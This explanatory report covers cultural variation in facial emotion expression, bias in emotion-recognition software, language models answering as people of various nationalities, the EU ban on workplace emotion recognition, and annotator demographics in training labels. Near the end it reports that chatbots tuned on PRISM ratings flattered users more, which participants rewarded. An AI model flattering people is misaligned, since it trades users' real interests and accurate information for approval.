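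The expected facial expressions are often missing outside the laboratory too, where emotions may be stronger and people have others to express them to. Winning a judo fight presumably makes people very happy, but only 8 of 55 winners in one field study and 25 of 119 in another produced the smile with raised cheeks that psychologists had associated with real happiness. Whether winners were interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy they said they were. Another team filmed families at home for four days and found that, in situations the researchers classed as anger, children raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time. The researchers suggested that parents find it easier to ignore a scowl than a whine.

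People pose the predicted expressions much more reliably than they make them spontaneously, which fits the idea that these expressions are partly a shared stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that even they portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity.

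All this evidence depends on imperfect ways of telling what people felt. Bodily measurements do not solve the problem, since skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. If some supposedly angry people were only bored, the 25% figure understates the link between scowls and anger, but the link would have to be much stronger to support the common view.

Defenders of universality say the review attacked a position nobody holds. Disa Sauter, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, told *Nature* that she knew of no emotion researcher who believes in a rigid match between six emotions and six faces. She and Jessica Tracy of the University of British Columbia want a richer list of emotions that separates joy, pride and compassion from general happiness. Tracy added that a slightly different angry face in one culture does not disprove the theory, because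 most people in most cultures recognise the usual one.

Researchers disagree partly about thresholds. Scientific American reports that some would see significant agreement if more than 20% of people chose the same label out of six, while others think 20% is far too low. Jack, who considers Ekman's threshold much too low, found "massive differences" between cultures in Ekman's early charts. Tracy's point is a good answer to the claim that expressions are arbitrary, but it does not help software makers much, because even the most typical expression of anger can be absent from most episodes of anger.

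An emotion can be universal without having a universal facial expression. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, whether an evolved emotion has a visible expression depends on whether showing it benefited our ancestors. Showing a child that a snake is frightening is useful, but people seldom gain by showing envy. Critics of Ekman can therefore accept that everyone feels fear.

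### Millions of videos

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, published in *Nature* in 2021 by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, made a new kind of argument for universality. Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, had already opposed Barrett publicly. When she criticised universality in a newspaper, he co-wrote a reply complaining that such disagreements belonged in scientific journals. For the new study, the researchers used a neural network to score 16 kinds of facial expression in millions of natural videos and checked what was happening when each appeared, instead of asking people what they saw in photographs. They found that particular expressions occurred in similar social contexts around the world.

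If people make the same face at weddings in Brazil and South Korea, for example, the link between face and occasion can hardly be an artefact of a laboratory word list. The method also captures faces people make in daily life, though only those filmed in videos that someone kept.

Barrett replied in the same journal. As later researchers on Cowen's side describe it, her concern was that English emotion words may have no exact equivalents in other languages, which is a problem for a network trained only on English labels. Suppose English-speaking annotators label a certain face "awe", and the network then detects "awe" at fireworks displays in every country, including some where people watching would call the same face fright. This would show that similar faces occur on similar occasions, but not that people everywhere read awe in them.

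Cowen and several colleagues largely conceded this in introducing their next study. They wrote that such networks had learned from ratings in a single culture, captured less than half of the variation in expression even within that culture, and produced many outputs that researchers had to discard because of perceptual bias. For example, a network might have learned to associate an emotion with older faces or women's faces.

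### Copying faces in six countries

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tried to remove both problems. They began with 4,659 photographs, which they call seed images. Some came from web searches for emotion words and situations, some from existing research collections, and 1,707 were still frames of people reacting to films. They then recruited 5,833 people in the United States, South Africa, China, India, Venezuela and Ethiopia.

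Each participant looked at a seed image and used a webcam to photograph themselves copying the expression. On the same page, they chose from 48 terms for emotions and mental states and rated the intensity of each from 0 to 100. People in India, South Africa and the United States used English, and the others used Chinese, Spanish or Amharic. The paper reports 423,193 copied expressions, about 90 for each seed. Its country totals add up to 473,436, so the reported figure is not exact, but no conclusion depends on it. Another 7,957 people then rated copies made in their own country, without seeing the seeds.

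The copying removes appearance as an explanation. Imagine a seed image of an elderly man with lowered brows, whom raters call disappointed partly because he is old. A network trained on such photographs could learn that wrinkles mean disappointment. In this study, the computer assigned seeds at random, so a student in Caracas, a middle-aged woman in Johannesburg and a young man in Addis Ababa might all copy the man's expression. Their photographs receive the same target ratings, but the people in them look nothing alike. In symbols,

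P(appearance of copier | expression copied) = P(appearance of copier).

The copier's appearance therefore does not help the network predict the ratings. To predict them well, it has to use the facial movements the copies share. The ratings themselves could still contain some bias, because the copiers gave theirs while looking at the elderly man. The researchers reduced this risk by averaging in ratings from people who had seen only the copies.

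They also did not assume that words match across languages. The network had 288 separate outputs, one for each of the 48 terms in each of the six countries, and it was not given any information linking the Spanish *enojo* to the English *anger*. It could have labelled the same face as joy in one country and sadness in another, even if people in both countries spoke the same language.

Finally, the researchers applied the trained network to the original seed images, which it had not seen in training, and compared its predictions with people's ratings. Call the table of predictions *X* and the table of human ratings *Y*. The researchers looked for a set of weights α, which mixes the 288 columns into a single score, such that

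Cov(*X*α, *Y*α)

is as large as possible. A high value means that the score computed from facial movement and the score computed from human ratings rise and fall together across the photographs. They then searched for further sets of weights that captured something new, and kept those that also worked on photographs left out of the calculation. Twenty-eight survived, and each is a *dimension*, a pattern of facial movement with a reliable meaning in at least one country.

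The paper reports strong evidence of universality for 21 of the 28:

| Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Direct translations matched in all six countries | 12, including anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, boredom, pain and triumph |
| Very close terms matched | 4, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others |
| Consistent everywhere, but not statistically significant in Ethiopia | 5: calmness, confusion, disappointment, distress and interest |
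| Subtle differences between countries | 3 |
| Stronger differences between countries | 4 |

A stricter count would be 16, leaving out the five for which the Ethiopian evidence was too weak. In one of the subtler differences, people in three countries associated a face with awkwardness, while Ethiopians associated it with determination and Venezuelans with craving.

Brooks and colleagues also report that the dimensions were 63% preserved across the six countries. This means that the six-country average explained 63% of the variation in how strongly each term was associated with each dimension in each country, not that 63% of expressions are universal. The other 37% of the variation could reflect real cultural differences, poor translations or chance, and the study cannot separate them.

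This is much better evidence than a few dozen posed photographs, and I don't expect the agreement on anger or joy to disappear in a larger sample.

The study has important limits, though. The researchers say they measured what faces convey to other people, not what the people making those faces felt. Someone who copies a stranger's scowl at a webcam may not be angry.

Participants also had to choose at least one of the supplied terms. A list of 48 gives them far more choice than a list of six, but someone who saw only a person "looking" could not say so. The seeds may also have contributed to the result, since a web search for an emotion word tends to return pictures that someone has already linked to it.

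The participants all had webcams, and many came from crowdsourcing platforms. They could well have learned some expressions from the same films, emojis and video calls, and the Hadza results suggest that such contact matters. Only 149 of the people who copied expressions were from Ethiopia, 26 of them women, and they made about 200 photographs each. Several of the researchers worked for Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-reading technology and benefits if facial expressions have rich, widely shared meanings. That does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want a replication by researchers with no financial stake in them.

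### From meaning to feeling

Many of the same researchers came closer to measuring feelings in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short, emotive videos and reporting what they felt. Facial expressions averaged across many viewers of each video predicted their average reported feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate.

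An advertiser could thus learn something about an audience from its faces, but an employer would learn much less about one applicant. Even the group result probably overstates how much faces normally reveal. Some people in the pilot studies had said they suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. The Japanese sample included only 61 people.

### Which claims survive

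The claim that facial expressions occur everywhere is fairly well supported. People in all six countries Brooks studied copied the same facial movements very similarly, and people born blind move their faces during emotions much as sighted people do. However, blind people can learn about expressions from conversation, so the similarity does not prove that the movements are innate. Also, as of 2019, Barrett and colleagues could not find a study that had systematically measured spontaneous expressions in a small, remote society.

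There is much less evidence that people everywhere make facial expressions equally often. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries even when people reported similar feelings. A system calibrated to the intensity of American smiles could therefore underestimate how much Japanese people are enjoying something.

How universal an expression's meaning is depends on whether "meaning" refers to what viewers read in the face or what the person making it feels. Viewers in six well-connected countries read many expressions alike, and Jack's work suggests that the broad message of pleasantness and intensity is more widely shared than the details. The Trobrianders' reading of the gasp is enough to refute strict universality for that face, but it doesn't show that most of the world disagrees about it. Inferring a person's feelings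 from their face is much harder to defend, since it often fails even within one culture. The 2021 video study supports a separate claim, that similar faces accompany similar occasions.

None of these experiments can show that everyone ought to value an expression, and people's tastes differ. Gosetti and Jack cite research in which Westerners associated broad smiles with intelligence and competence, while people in some Eastern cultures associated them with naivety or incompetence. An interview tool that gave extra marks for a broad smile would favour Western tastes, even if every applicant and interviewer agreed that the smile meant happiness.

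## How emotion-reading systems and chatbots handle cultural difference

Software that reads emotions from faces usually returns a probability for each emotion on a fixed list. *Beyond Universality* (Singh, Dandapat and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a classifier handles a five-second video clip. A face detector finds the face in 16 frames, and the program scales them to the same size. A neural network condenses the frames into a list of 768 numbers, called features. The last layers turn these into seven scores, one for each of Ekman's six emotions and one for a neutral face.

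A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the score for emotion *k*, and the sum runs over all seven,

P(*k* | face) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If a clip scores 2 for neutral, 1 for anger, 0 for sadness and −2 for each of the other four labels, the formula gives about 63% for neutral, 23% for anger and 9% for sadness. If the anger score rises from 1 to 2.5, anger rises to 58% and becomes the answer. The seven probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier can't indicate that none of the labels fits, as when someone is only squinting at the sun. The 58% is at best an estimate of how often annotators would call such a face angry, not the probability that the person is angry.

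Developers build the universality assumption into a program before it processes any faces. They usually take their list of emotions from Ekman, and they treat an annotator's label for a face as the emotion itself. They then train one set of weights for everyone, so a given facial movement should count towards the same emotion wherever a person comes from.

A network can still treat groups differently, because photographs show skin, hair and bone structure as well as muscle movement. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) examined four widely used collections of labelled photographs. Men made up 62% of the faces but about four-fifths of the angry ones. A network trained on these collections could lower its average error by giving men a slightly higher anger score.

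The right answer is also hard to determine. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, ran three ready-made models on the same recorded utterances, one for faces, one for voices and one for the words. All three picked the same emotion for only 4% of the utterances, and each picked a different one for 54%. The models' lists of emotions did not quite match, which explains some of the disagreement. A company that bought only one of the models would not have noticed it.

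### Smiling faces labelled angry

Rhue (2018) conducted an early test of racial bias in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, running photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-reading services. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. One rated Black players as angrier even when Rhue controlled for how much each player was smiling. The other, Microsoft's, reported more contempt in Black players with ambiguous expressions, but this gap closed as their smiles widened.

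Rhue controlled for smiling, so the first result cannot be just because white players smiled more. The players may still have differed in other ways, such as how far they lowered their brows. Testing a commercial service from outside cannot show whether its training photographs or their labels caused the result. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) could also examine the training data. They tested two models on FairFace, a set of 108,000 faces that annotators had sorted by apparent race. One model was trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, both large collections of photographs from the web. In samples of the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, many people were smiling or had no visible expression.

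| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. If a smiling or blank face should never count as a negative expression, at most 44% of the negative labels on white faces were right, compared with 16% of those on Black faces. A security guard who acted on these labels would be wrong about Black people much more often. (The difference in smiles between white and Latino faces could be due to chance.)

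Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to assign a negative emotion to smiling people who were not white. Their figures do not quite establish this, because the researchers started with the faces labelled negative and counted how many were smiling. If a model wrongly labelled 5% of the smiles negative in two groups with 600 smiling faces each, it would make 30 such mistakes per group. If it also labelled 100 scowls negative in the first group but only 60 in the second, smiles would make up 23% of the negative labels in the first (30 of 130) and 33% in the second (30 of 90), even though a smiling person would run the same risk in both. To measure that risk, an auditor would have to collect smiling faces of each race and count how many the model labelled negative.

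The training images are one likely cause of the errors. Only 4% of the AffectNet and RAF-DB photographs that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. In the four collections that Hosseini and colleagues examined, which include these two, software classed 59% of the faces as white, 13.5% as Asian, 8.3% as Black and 1.9% as Indian. Khan and Stinson also judged that 41% of the photographs they sampled were posed, based on clues such as studio lighting, a plain background or a recognisable actor, although the collections are supposed to show natural expressions.

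Biased labels are another possibility. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged the expressions of people of other races more negatively, but Khan and Stinson's own sample contained too few dark-skinned people to show whether the annotators had done this. Figures from Hosseini and colleagues allow a rough check. About 7% of the Black faces and 8% of the white ones are labelled angry, so the models cannot simply have learned that Black people are labelled angry more often. Annotators may still have misread particular faces.

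When a model labels a smile as angry, a real difference in expression is the least likely explanation. People may well smile for different reasons in different places, but these models are supposed to classify the expression, and Khan and Stinson identified smiles by the movement of the mouth.

More data or a better model may not be enough to close the gaps between groups. Hosseini and colleagues compared six models and found the largest gaps in the two most accurate. They had not trained one of these, GPT-4o-mini, on any of the four photograph collections. However, they scored each model on the expression with the largest gap, so a few photographs of a rare expression such as disgust could have had a large effect on a model's score.

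The evidence on East Asian faces is weaker. Singh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of four groups and measured the share of each expression it identified correctly, averaged over the seven expressions. The classifier for East Asian faces scored 60.6% and the one for white faces 63.1%. When every clip counted equally, which gave common expressions more weight, the East Asian classifier scored very slightly higher, at 62.9% against 62.7%.

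The type of footage probably doesn't explain the 2.5-point gap, since both groups' clips came from the same collection of film scenes. The smaller number of East Asian clips (4,556 against 5,801) may explain it. The gap may also reflect a real difference, since Jack's Chinese participants expected the six emotions to look less distinct from one another than her European participants did. It is too small to show which explanation is right.

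### What chatbots expect people to feel

Chatbots have to deal with cultural difference when people ask them how someone would react, or use them in place of human research participants. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 598 people from an earlier study: 198 white Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. The participants had imagined four situations, such as doing well in an exam or hearing that something bad had happened to their family. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly), they rated how strongly they would express various emotions when discussing each situation with friends and relatives.

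The study contrasted two kinds of social emotion. *Engaging* emotions, such as friendly feelings, guilt and shame, tie people to one another, while *disengaging* emotions, such as pride, anger and frustration, express a person's separateness. Mexicans and Chileans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly, and white Americans disengaging ones. (One table in the paper swaps anger and guilt. This is probably a misprint, because the definitions are clear and the researchers reproduced the human results with their own method.)

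Bhattacharyya and colleagues told each model to answer as a person from one of the three groups, using Spanish for the Mexican and Chilean personas. They asked about one emotion in one situation at a time and repeated every question 190 times. With 12 emotions, four situations, three personas and six models, this produced 164,160 answers.

All six models reversed the human pattern for the white American persona, expressing engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones. This is surprising, because white Americans are probably the group best represented in the models' training data. All six gave the Mexican and Chilean personas the right pattern, but this may be only weak evidence that they capture cultural differences. A model that favoured warm feelings for everyone would get Latin Americans right and white Americans wrong, even if it had no information about either group.

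The researchers suspect this is roughly what happened, because developers tune models on human ratings, which may reward a warm and agreeable manner, but they did not test this explanation. When they asked the models to choose directly between an engaging and a disengaging emotion, only Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the human pattern for white Americans, and only narrowly.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The researchers measured this with the effective number of categories,

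*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that fall on point *i* of the scale. If half the answers are 5 and half are 6, *N* is 2, and if all six ratings are equally common, *N* is 6. For white Americans, *N* averaged 4.94 among the people and 2.79 among the models. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, mostly made no significant difference. It did make Qwen 3's answers more varied, but they then matched the human patterns less well.

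Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. A model asked about the same unnamed white American 190 times could reasonably answer for a typical person each time, whereas 190 real people would have their own ages, jobs and tempers. But a market researcher who uses such answers in place of a survey will underestimate how much customers differ.

Switching the questions for the Mexican and Chilean personas from Spanish to English brought all six models closer to the human results. A company therefore cannot assume that translating its chatbot into Spanish will help it understand Mexicans better. Newer models have since replaced all six, and the comparison relies on a single human study, in which people reported what they would express rather than what they had expressed.

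*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) used a better source of correct answers, a set of descriptions collected in the 1990s from students in many countries. Each student described events in which they had felt a particular emotion, so the labels came from the people who felt the emotions. Turdubaeva and Lee gave 5,250 of these descriptions to six older models, told each model to answer as someone from each of 15 countries, and asked what emotion that person would feel.

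Language models were asked to identify emotions from descriptions of events while answering as people of different nationalities. Accuracy depended more on the country where the event took place than on the assigned nationality, which made little difference. Events from China and Zambia were the hardest. GPT-4o got about 62% of the Chinese events right on average, and 67% when it answered as a Chinese person. Mistral's model did slightly better on Chinese events with a Brazilian persona than with a Chinese one. The models also answered "shame" more often when given a Chinese persona, which fits a finding in psychology but could equally be a stereotype. All the descriptions were in English and many were translated, so some of the difficulty may come from lost detail rather than culture.

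### Training for each culture

One response is to train systems on each culture separately. Singh and colleagues built a dataset called GCC-FER for this purpose, with 23,934 clips of people they class as African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian. They measured how strongly each group used 20 facial movements on average, and used these profiles to adjust the classifier. If *f* is the list of features for a clip and *c* is the group, the adjusted features are

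*f*′ = *a*(*c*) × *f* + *b*(*c*),

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that the system learns for each group and applies to each feature in turn. If people in one group tended to raise their cheeks less when they smiled, for example, the system could give extra weight to a small movement of the cheeks.

The adjustment raised the average share of each expression that the classifier correctly identified from 54.2% to 61.7%. It isn't clear how much of this gain has to do with culture. On a second dataset containing only film clips, the full method gained 10.8 points, but a version that used one worldwide profile gained 5.8.

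The group label may also help only because some emotions are more common in one group's clips than in another's. Surprise accounts for 14% of the East Asian clips but under 4% of the African ones, so a system given the label can make a better guess without learning how either group expresses surprise. Such differences could arise because the African and South Asian clips came from YouTube and the others from films.

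Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ArtECulture*, studied the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers rather than those that faces express. Native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic looked at 6,792 artworks and chose an emotion for each. For a picture of someone gazing alone at the moon, most Chinese speakers chose sadness, while most English and Arabic speakers chose contentment. The majority choice was the same in all three groups for only 14% of the artworks.

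The researchers asked 16 models to predict each group's majority answer. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 49.9% right, and every model did best on English speakers. Predicting how people react to a painting is a different task from rating how strongly someone would express pride, so this result does not contradict the finding about white Americans.

Giving Qwen3.6-27B notes on what objects such as the moon tend to evoke in each culture raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 55.6%. Training it further on the annotators' answers raised its accuracy to 68.5%, though its explanations became shorter and vaguer. As with GCC-FER, some of the improvement from the notes had little to do with culture. When the researchers gave Qwen notes about the wrong culture, its accuracy still rose from 44.8% to 50.1%, about half the gain from the correct notes.

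A critic could object that such training replaces one stereotype with several. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that people could misread results like theirs as rules about how members of a group behave, and point out that class, region and migration also shape how people in each country express emotion.

A group label can hide a lot of disagreement within the group. Chen and colleagues kept only artworks on which a majority in each group agreed, and even then the most popular emotion received about 70% of the Arabic speakers' votes. A model that always gave the correct Arabic answer would therefore contradict about three in ten of those votes. Most of the Arabic speakers the researchers recruited directly lived in Egypt, so the label might fit a Moroccan user even less well.

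Another problem with GCC-FER is that its culture labels are based on people's faces. Two annotators and a computer program sorted people into the four groups, and a clip stayed in the dataset if any two of the three agreed. A Black Londoner and a Kenyan farmer would both count as African, and the system would make the same adjustment when reading their expressions. The system also sorts everyone's expressions into the same seven categories, so it adapts to how people in a group show anger without testing whether anger is a useful category for them.

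Defenders of culture-specific training can fairly answer that a universal system also stereotypes people, often worse. For 86% of the artworks, any single worldwide answer would be wrong about the majority in at least one of the three groups. The group answer is better on average, which is enough for a museum choosing a cheerful poster for its Cairo branch, but not for judging one person, who may be among the three in ten it doesn't fit.

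A chatbot could avoid much of the problem by reporting the spread of reactions instead of only the majority's, or by asking the user. As a next step, Chen and colleagues suggest using labels that preserve disagreement within each group.

### The European ban

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving.

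The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* analyses the European Commission's guidelines on the Act's ban on emotion recognition. Under the guidelines, the ban also covers hiring and school admissions. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and the medical exception does not cover monitoring staff for stress or burnout. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an airline may use a system that detects when a pilot is getting tired.

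Detecting a smile is also allowed, as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. The phone maker could sell its smile-triggered camera to an office, but an employer could not use the same software to check whether staff were happy. A shop may still use emotion recognition on its customers, but the Act classes such systems as high-risk, and the shop must not use them to track its employees. The ban does not cover written text, so it does not apply to a chatbot that infers from an employee's typed messages that she is unhappy.

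The Act's preamble gives two main grounds. The first, according to the European Commission's *Recital 44*, is that these systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and do not generalise well, and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues found largely the same faults in the science. The second is that employers and schools hold power over the people they monitor, who could be treated unfairly as a result.

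Lawyers disagree about how much the ban should depend on the first ground. *Teaching without emotions*, an article on a legal blog, reports the criticism that the ban would lose its justification if the technology improved. It rejects this reading because the Act sets no level of accuracy at which emotion recognition becomes acceptable. On this view, an employer could not escape the ban by buying a classifier that worked equally well for every culture. This seems the better reading, since an employee may have good reason to hide irritation from her manager, and an accurate system would be worse for her than an unreliable one.

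The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. Regulators had already used older law against the practice. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy rules by analysing emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop.

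## Whose judgements become labels and categories

Developers usually give each training example a single label, even when annotators disagree about it. They may keep the majority's answer, average the answers, or discard every example without a unanimous answer. An example's label can therefore depend on which method the developers choose and which annotators they hire.

### Ten annotators, one label

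Suppose a firm is building a filter for offensive comments and asks ten people about one comment. Eight belong to group A and two to group B. Two of the As and both Bs find it offensive, so the firm labels it harmless by six votes to four, and the filter learns to let similar comments through. If the firm had instead asked four people from each group, and each group had objected at the same rate as before, one A and all four Bs would have found the comment offensive. The firm would then have labelled it offensive by five votes to three.

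If *w* is the share of annotators who belong to group A, the share who object is

0.25*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.75*w*.

This is more than half whenever *w* is below two-thirds. The firm therefore settles the label when it recruits, probably without noticing.

Recruiting a representative panel does not settle whose answer ought to count. If a fifth of the site's users are Bs, the panel of ten matches the users exactly, and the As still outvote the Bs. The balanced panel gives Bs four times as much influence per user as As. That may be reasonable for a comment about Bs, but the firm would need another justification for a comment on an unrelated subject, such as parking.

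Real panels are often smaller. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) point out in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that in many language datasets only three to five people label each comment. If the firm draws three annotators at random for each comment from a workforce that is 80% A, the chance of getting no Bs is 0.8³, or 51%. Only As would label about half the comments, even though Bs make up a fifth of the workforce.

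Suppose a firm asks ten people to judge an item, and four object to it, including the only two from group B. Recording that four of ten objected is better than recording "harmless", because the firm can decide later how many objections are too many. But the count does not show that both people from group B objected. Two people are also too few to reveal much about a group. If only 60% of group B would object, two members chosen at random would both object 36% of the time.

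### Do gender, race and country predict labels?

Real groups seldom differ as much as the invented ones. In *NLPositionality* (2023), Sebastin Santy and colleagues collected new labels from 1,096 people in 87 countries and compared them with existing datasets and models for hate speech and social acceptability. The existing labels and predictions best matched the answers of Western, white, younger and college-educated people. Other researchers have looked for differences between annotators within a dataset. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) lists studies that found effects of country, race, gender or age, and others that found none.

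Some of the conflict is statistical. In the POPQUORN dataset, 262 people gave about 13,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, or roughly 50 each. If a few of the women are strict, an analyst who treats every rating as independent will see hundreds of strict ratings from women and may conclude that women in general are stricter. Maurer and colleagues accounted for differences in strictness between annotators and in offensiveness between comments. After this correction, no characteristic of the annotators clearly predicted their ratings by itself, either in POPQUORN or in a second dataset on hate speech. An earlier study of POPQUORN had found effects of gender and age. Maurer and colleagues' method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so it could have missed small ones.

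Combinations of characteristics mattered more. In the hate speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so age had little effect overall. A third dataset gave tentative evidence that women rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do. Hindu annotators appeared less likely to find slang and misspellings hateful only because they happened to receive more of the comments that contained them.

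Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos reached a more positive result, finding that gender and race consistently helped to explain disagreements between raters in four datasets, one of which Maurer and colleagues had also used. They looked for comments whose ratings clustered around two separate points on the scale. If the ratings within each gender cluster around a single point, gender explains at least part of the split. They then checked whether real groups explained more of the split than random groups of the same size.

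Both studies can be right. If women find one comment toxic and men find it harmless, while the reverse is true of another comment, women's average rating could equal men's. A search for a general effect of gender would then find nothing, even though gender explains both disputes. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments in two datasets that stayed polarised however they divided the few available annotators, so no grouping explained those disputes.

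*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports no significant effect of gender on how people labelled tweets for sexism, a subject on which men and women might seem most likely to differ. The majority of men and the majority of women chose the same label 74% of the time. Ethnicity did matter, and the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If someone in that group had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an otherwise similar African annotator would have a chance of about 6%. Differences between the tweets still accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. Both findings can hold if few of the annotators were African, because a large effect in a small group adds little to the total variation.

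*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each socio-demographic characteristic explained. Across three datasets, none explained more than 6.2%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

Differences between groups can matter even when these figures are small. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men find a comment offensive, and half the annotators are women. The total variance of the yes-or-no answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the part due to gender is 0.1² = 0.01, so gender explains 4% of the variation. Two women agree 52% of the time, and a woman and a man 48%. But a large panel deciding by majority vote would almost certainly label the comment offensive if its members were all women, and harmless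 if they were all men.

Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting a person's answer into three parts,

*y* = *c* + *d* + *e*,

where *c* is how people in general see the text, *d* is the shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and *e* is everything personal. Averaging over *n* people reduces the variance of the personal part from σ² to σ²/*n*, but does not remove a shift that the whole group shares. When they gave language models the annotators' profiles, the models became little or no better at predicting individual answers but estimated the averages of groups and whole populations more accurately. An annotator's gender is thus poor evidence of what she thinks about a comment, yet the gender balance of a panel can still decide the label.

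### Tuning models on different groups' ratings

The people who rate a chatbot's answers can affect how it behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters of the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds and not points on the scale.)

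The researchers then tuned seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. Models tuned on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than models tuned on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Models tuned on white participants' ratings scored nearly five points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on Black participants' ratings.

The experiment is good evidence that a group's standards carry over into a model, but it cannot establish whose standards are better, or that the Black raters taught the models badly. The scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had checked against human experts. If Black participants recognise emotional awareness in answers that GPT-4o-mini scores low, a model that learns their judgements accurately will lose points.

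How the ratings were combined mattered more than the choice of group. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for unanimous answers only. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data matters too, since requiring unanimity left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. But averaging the ratings, which also produces one label per answer, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Unlike a majority vote, an average partly reflects how strongly the minority objected.

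Developers often train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then use its scores instead of asking people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the answers that several reward models scored highly on social, political and economic questions with the opinions of demographic groups. The models consistently scored some groups' opinions higher than others', although overall agreement with people depended most on the choice of model. A company that downloads a ready-made reward model therefore adopts its raters' opinions, perhaps without knowing who the raters were.

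PRISM, a dataset from 2024, was an attempt to widen the pool of raters. It contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored answers from 21 language models. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of them back to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. When people chose between the first responses, the results were:

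| Chatbot | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Tuned on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for the individual | 31.8% |
| Tuned on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Not tuned on PRISM | 22.0% |
| Not tuned on PRISM, but given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings, and adjusting the chatbot to the individual added little. Describing users to the chatbot made it less popular, largely because its answers were shorter. The versions that received only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, were rated 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for the individually adjusted chatbot.

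Pooling may not work equally well for everyone. Every participant had contributed to the pool, which leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people, and an overall average can hide worse results for some groups. The tuned chatbots also flattered people more, which participants rewarded but which may not be good for them in the long run.

### When a label has a right answer

Many labels, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, are either right or wrong. If nine annotators see a bicycle and the tenth does not, the firm can correct the tenth without asking about his background.

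It can matter who the annotators are even when their answers can be checked against a source. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the mistakes than enthusiasts did, and attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than demographics. People also let more errors through when correcting them took extra work. A majority vote among enthusiasts would not remove these errors, because they would tend to accept the same wrong figures.

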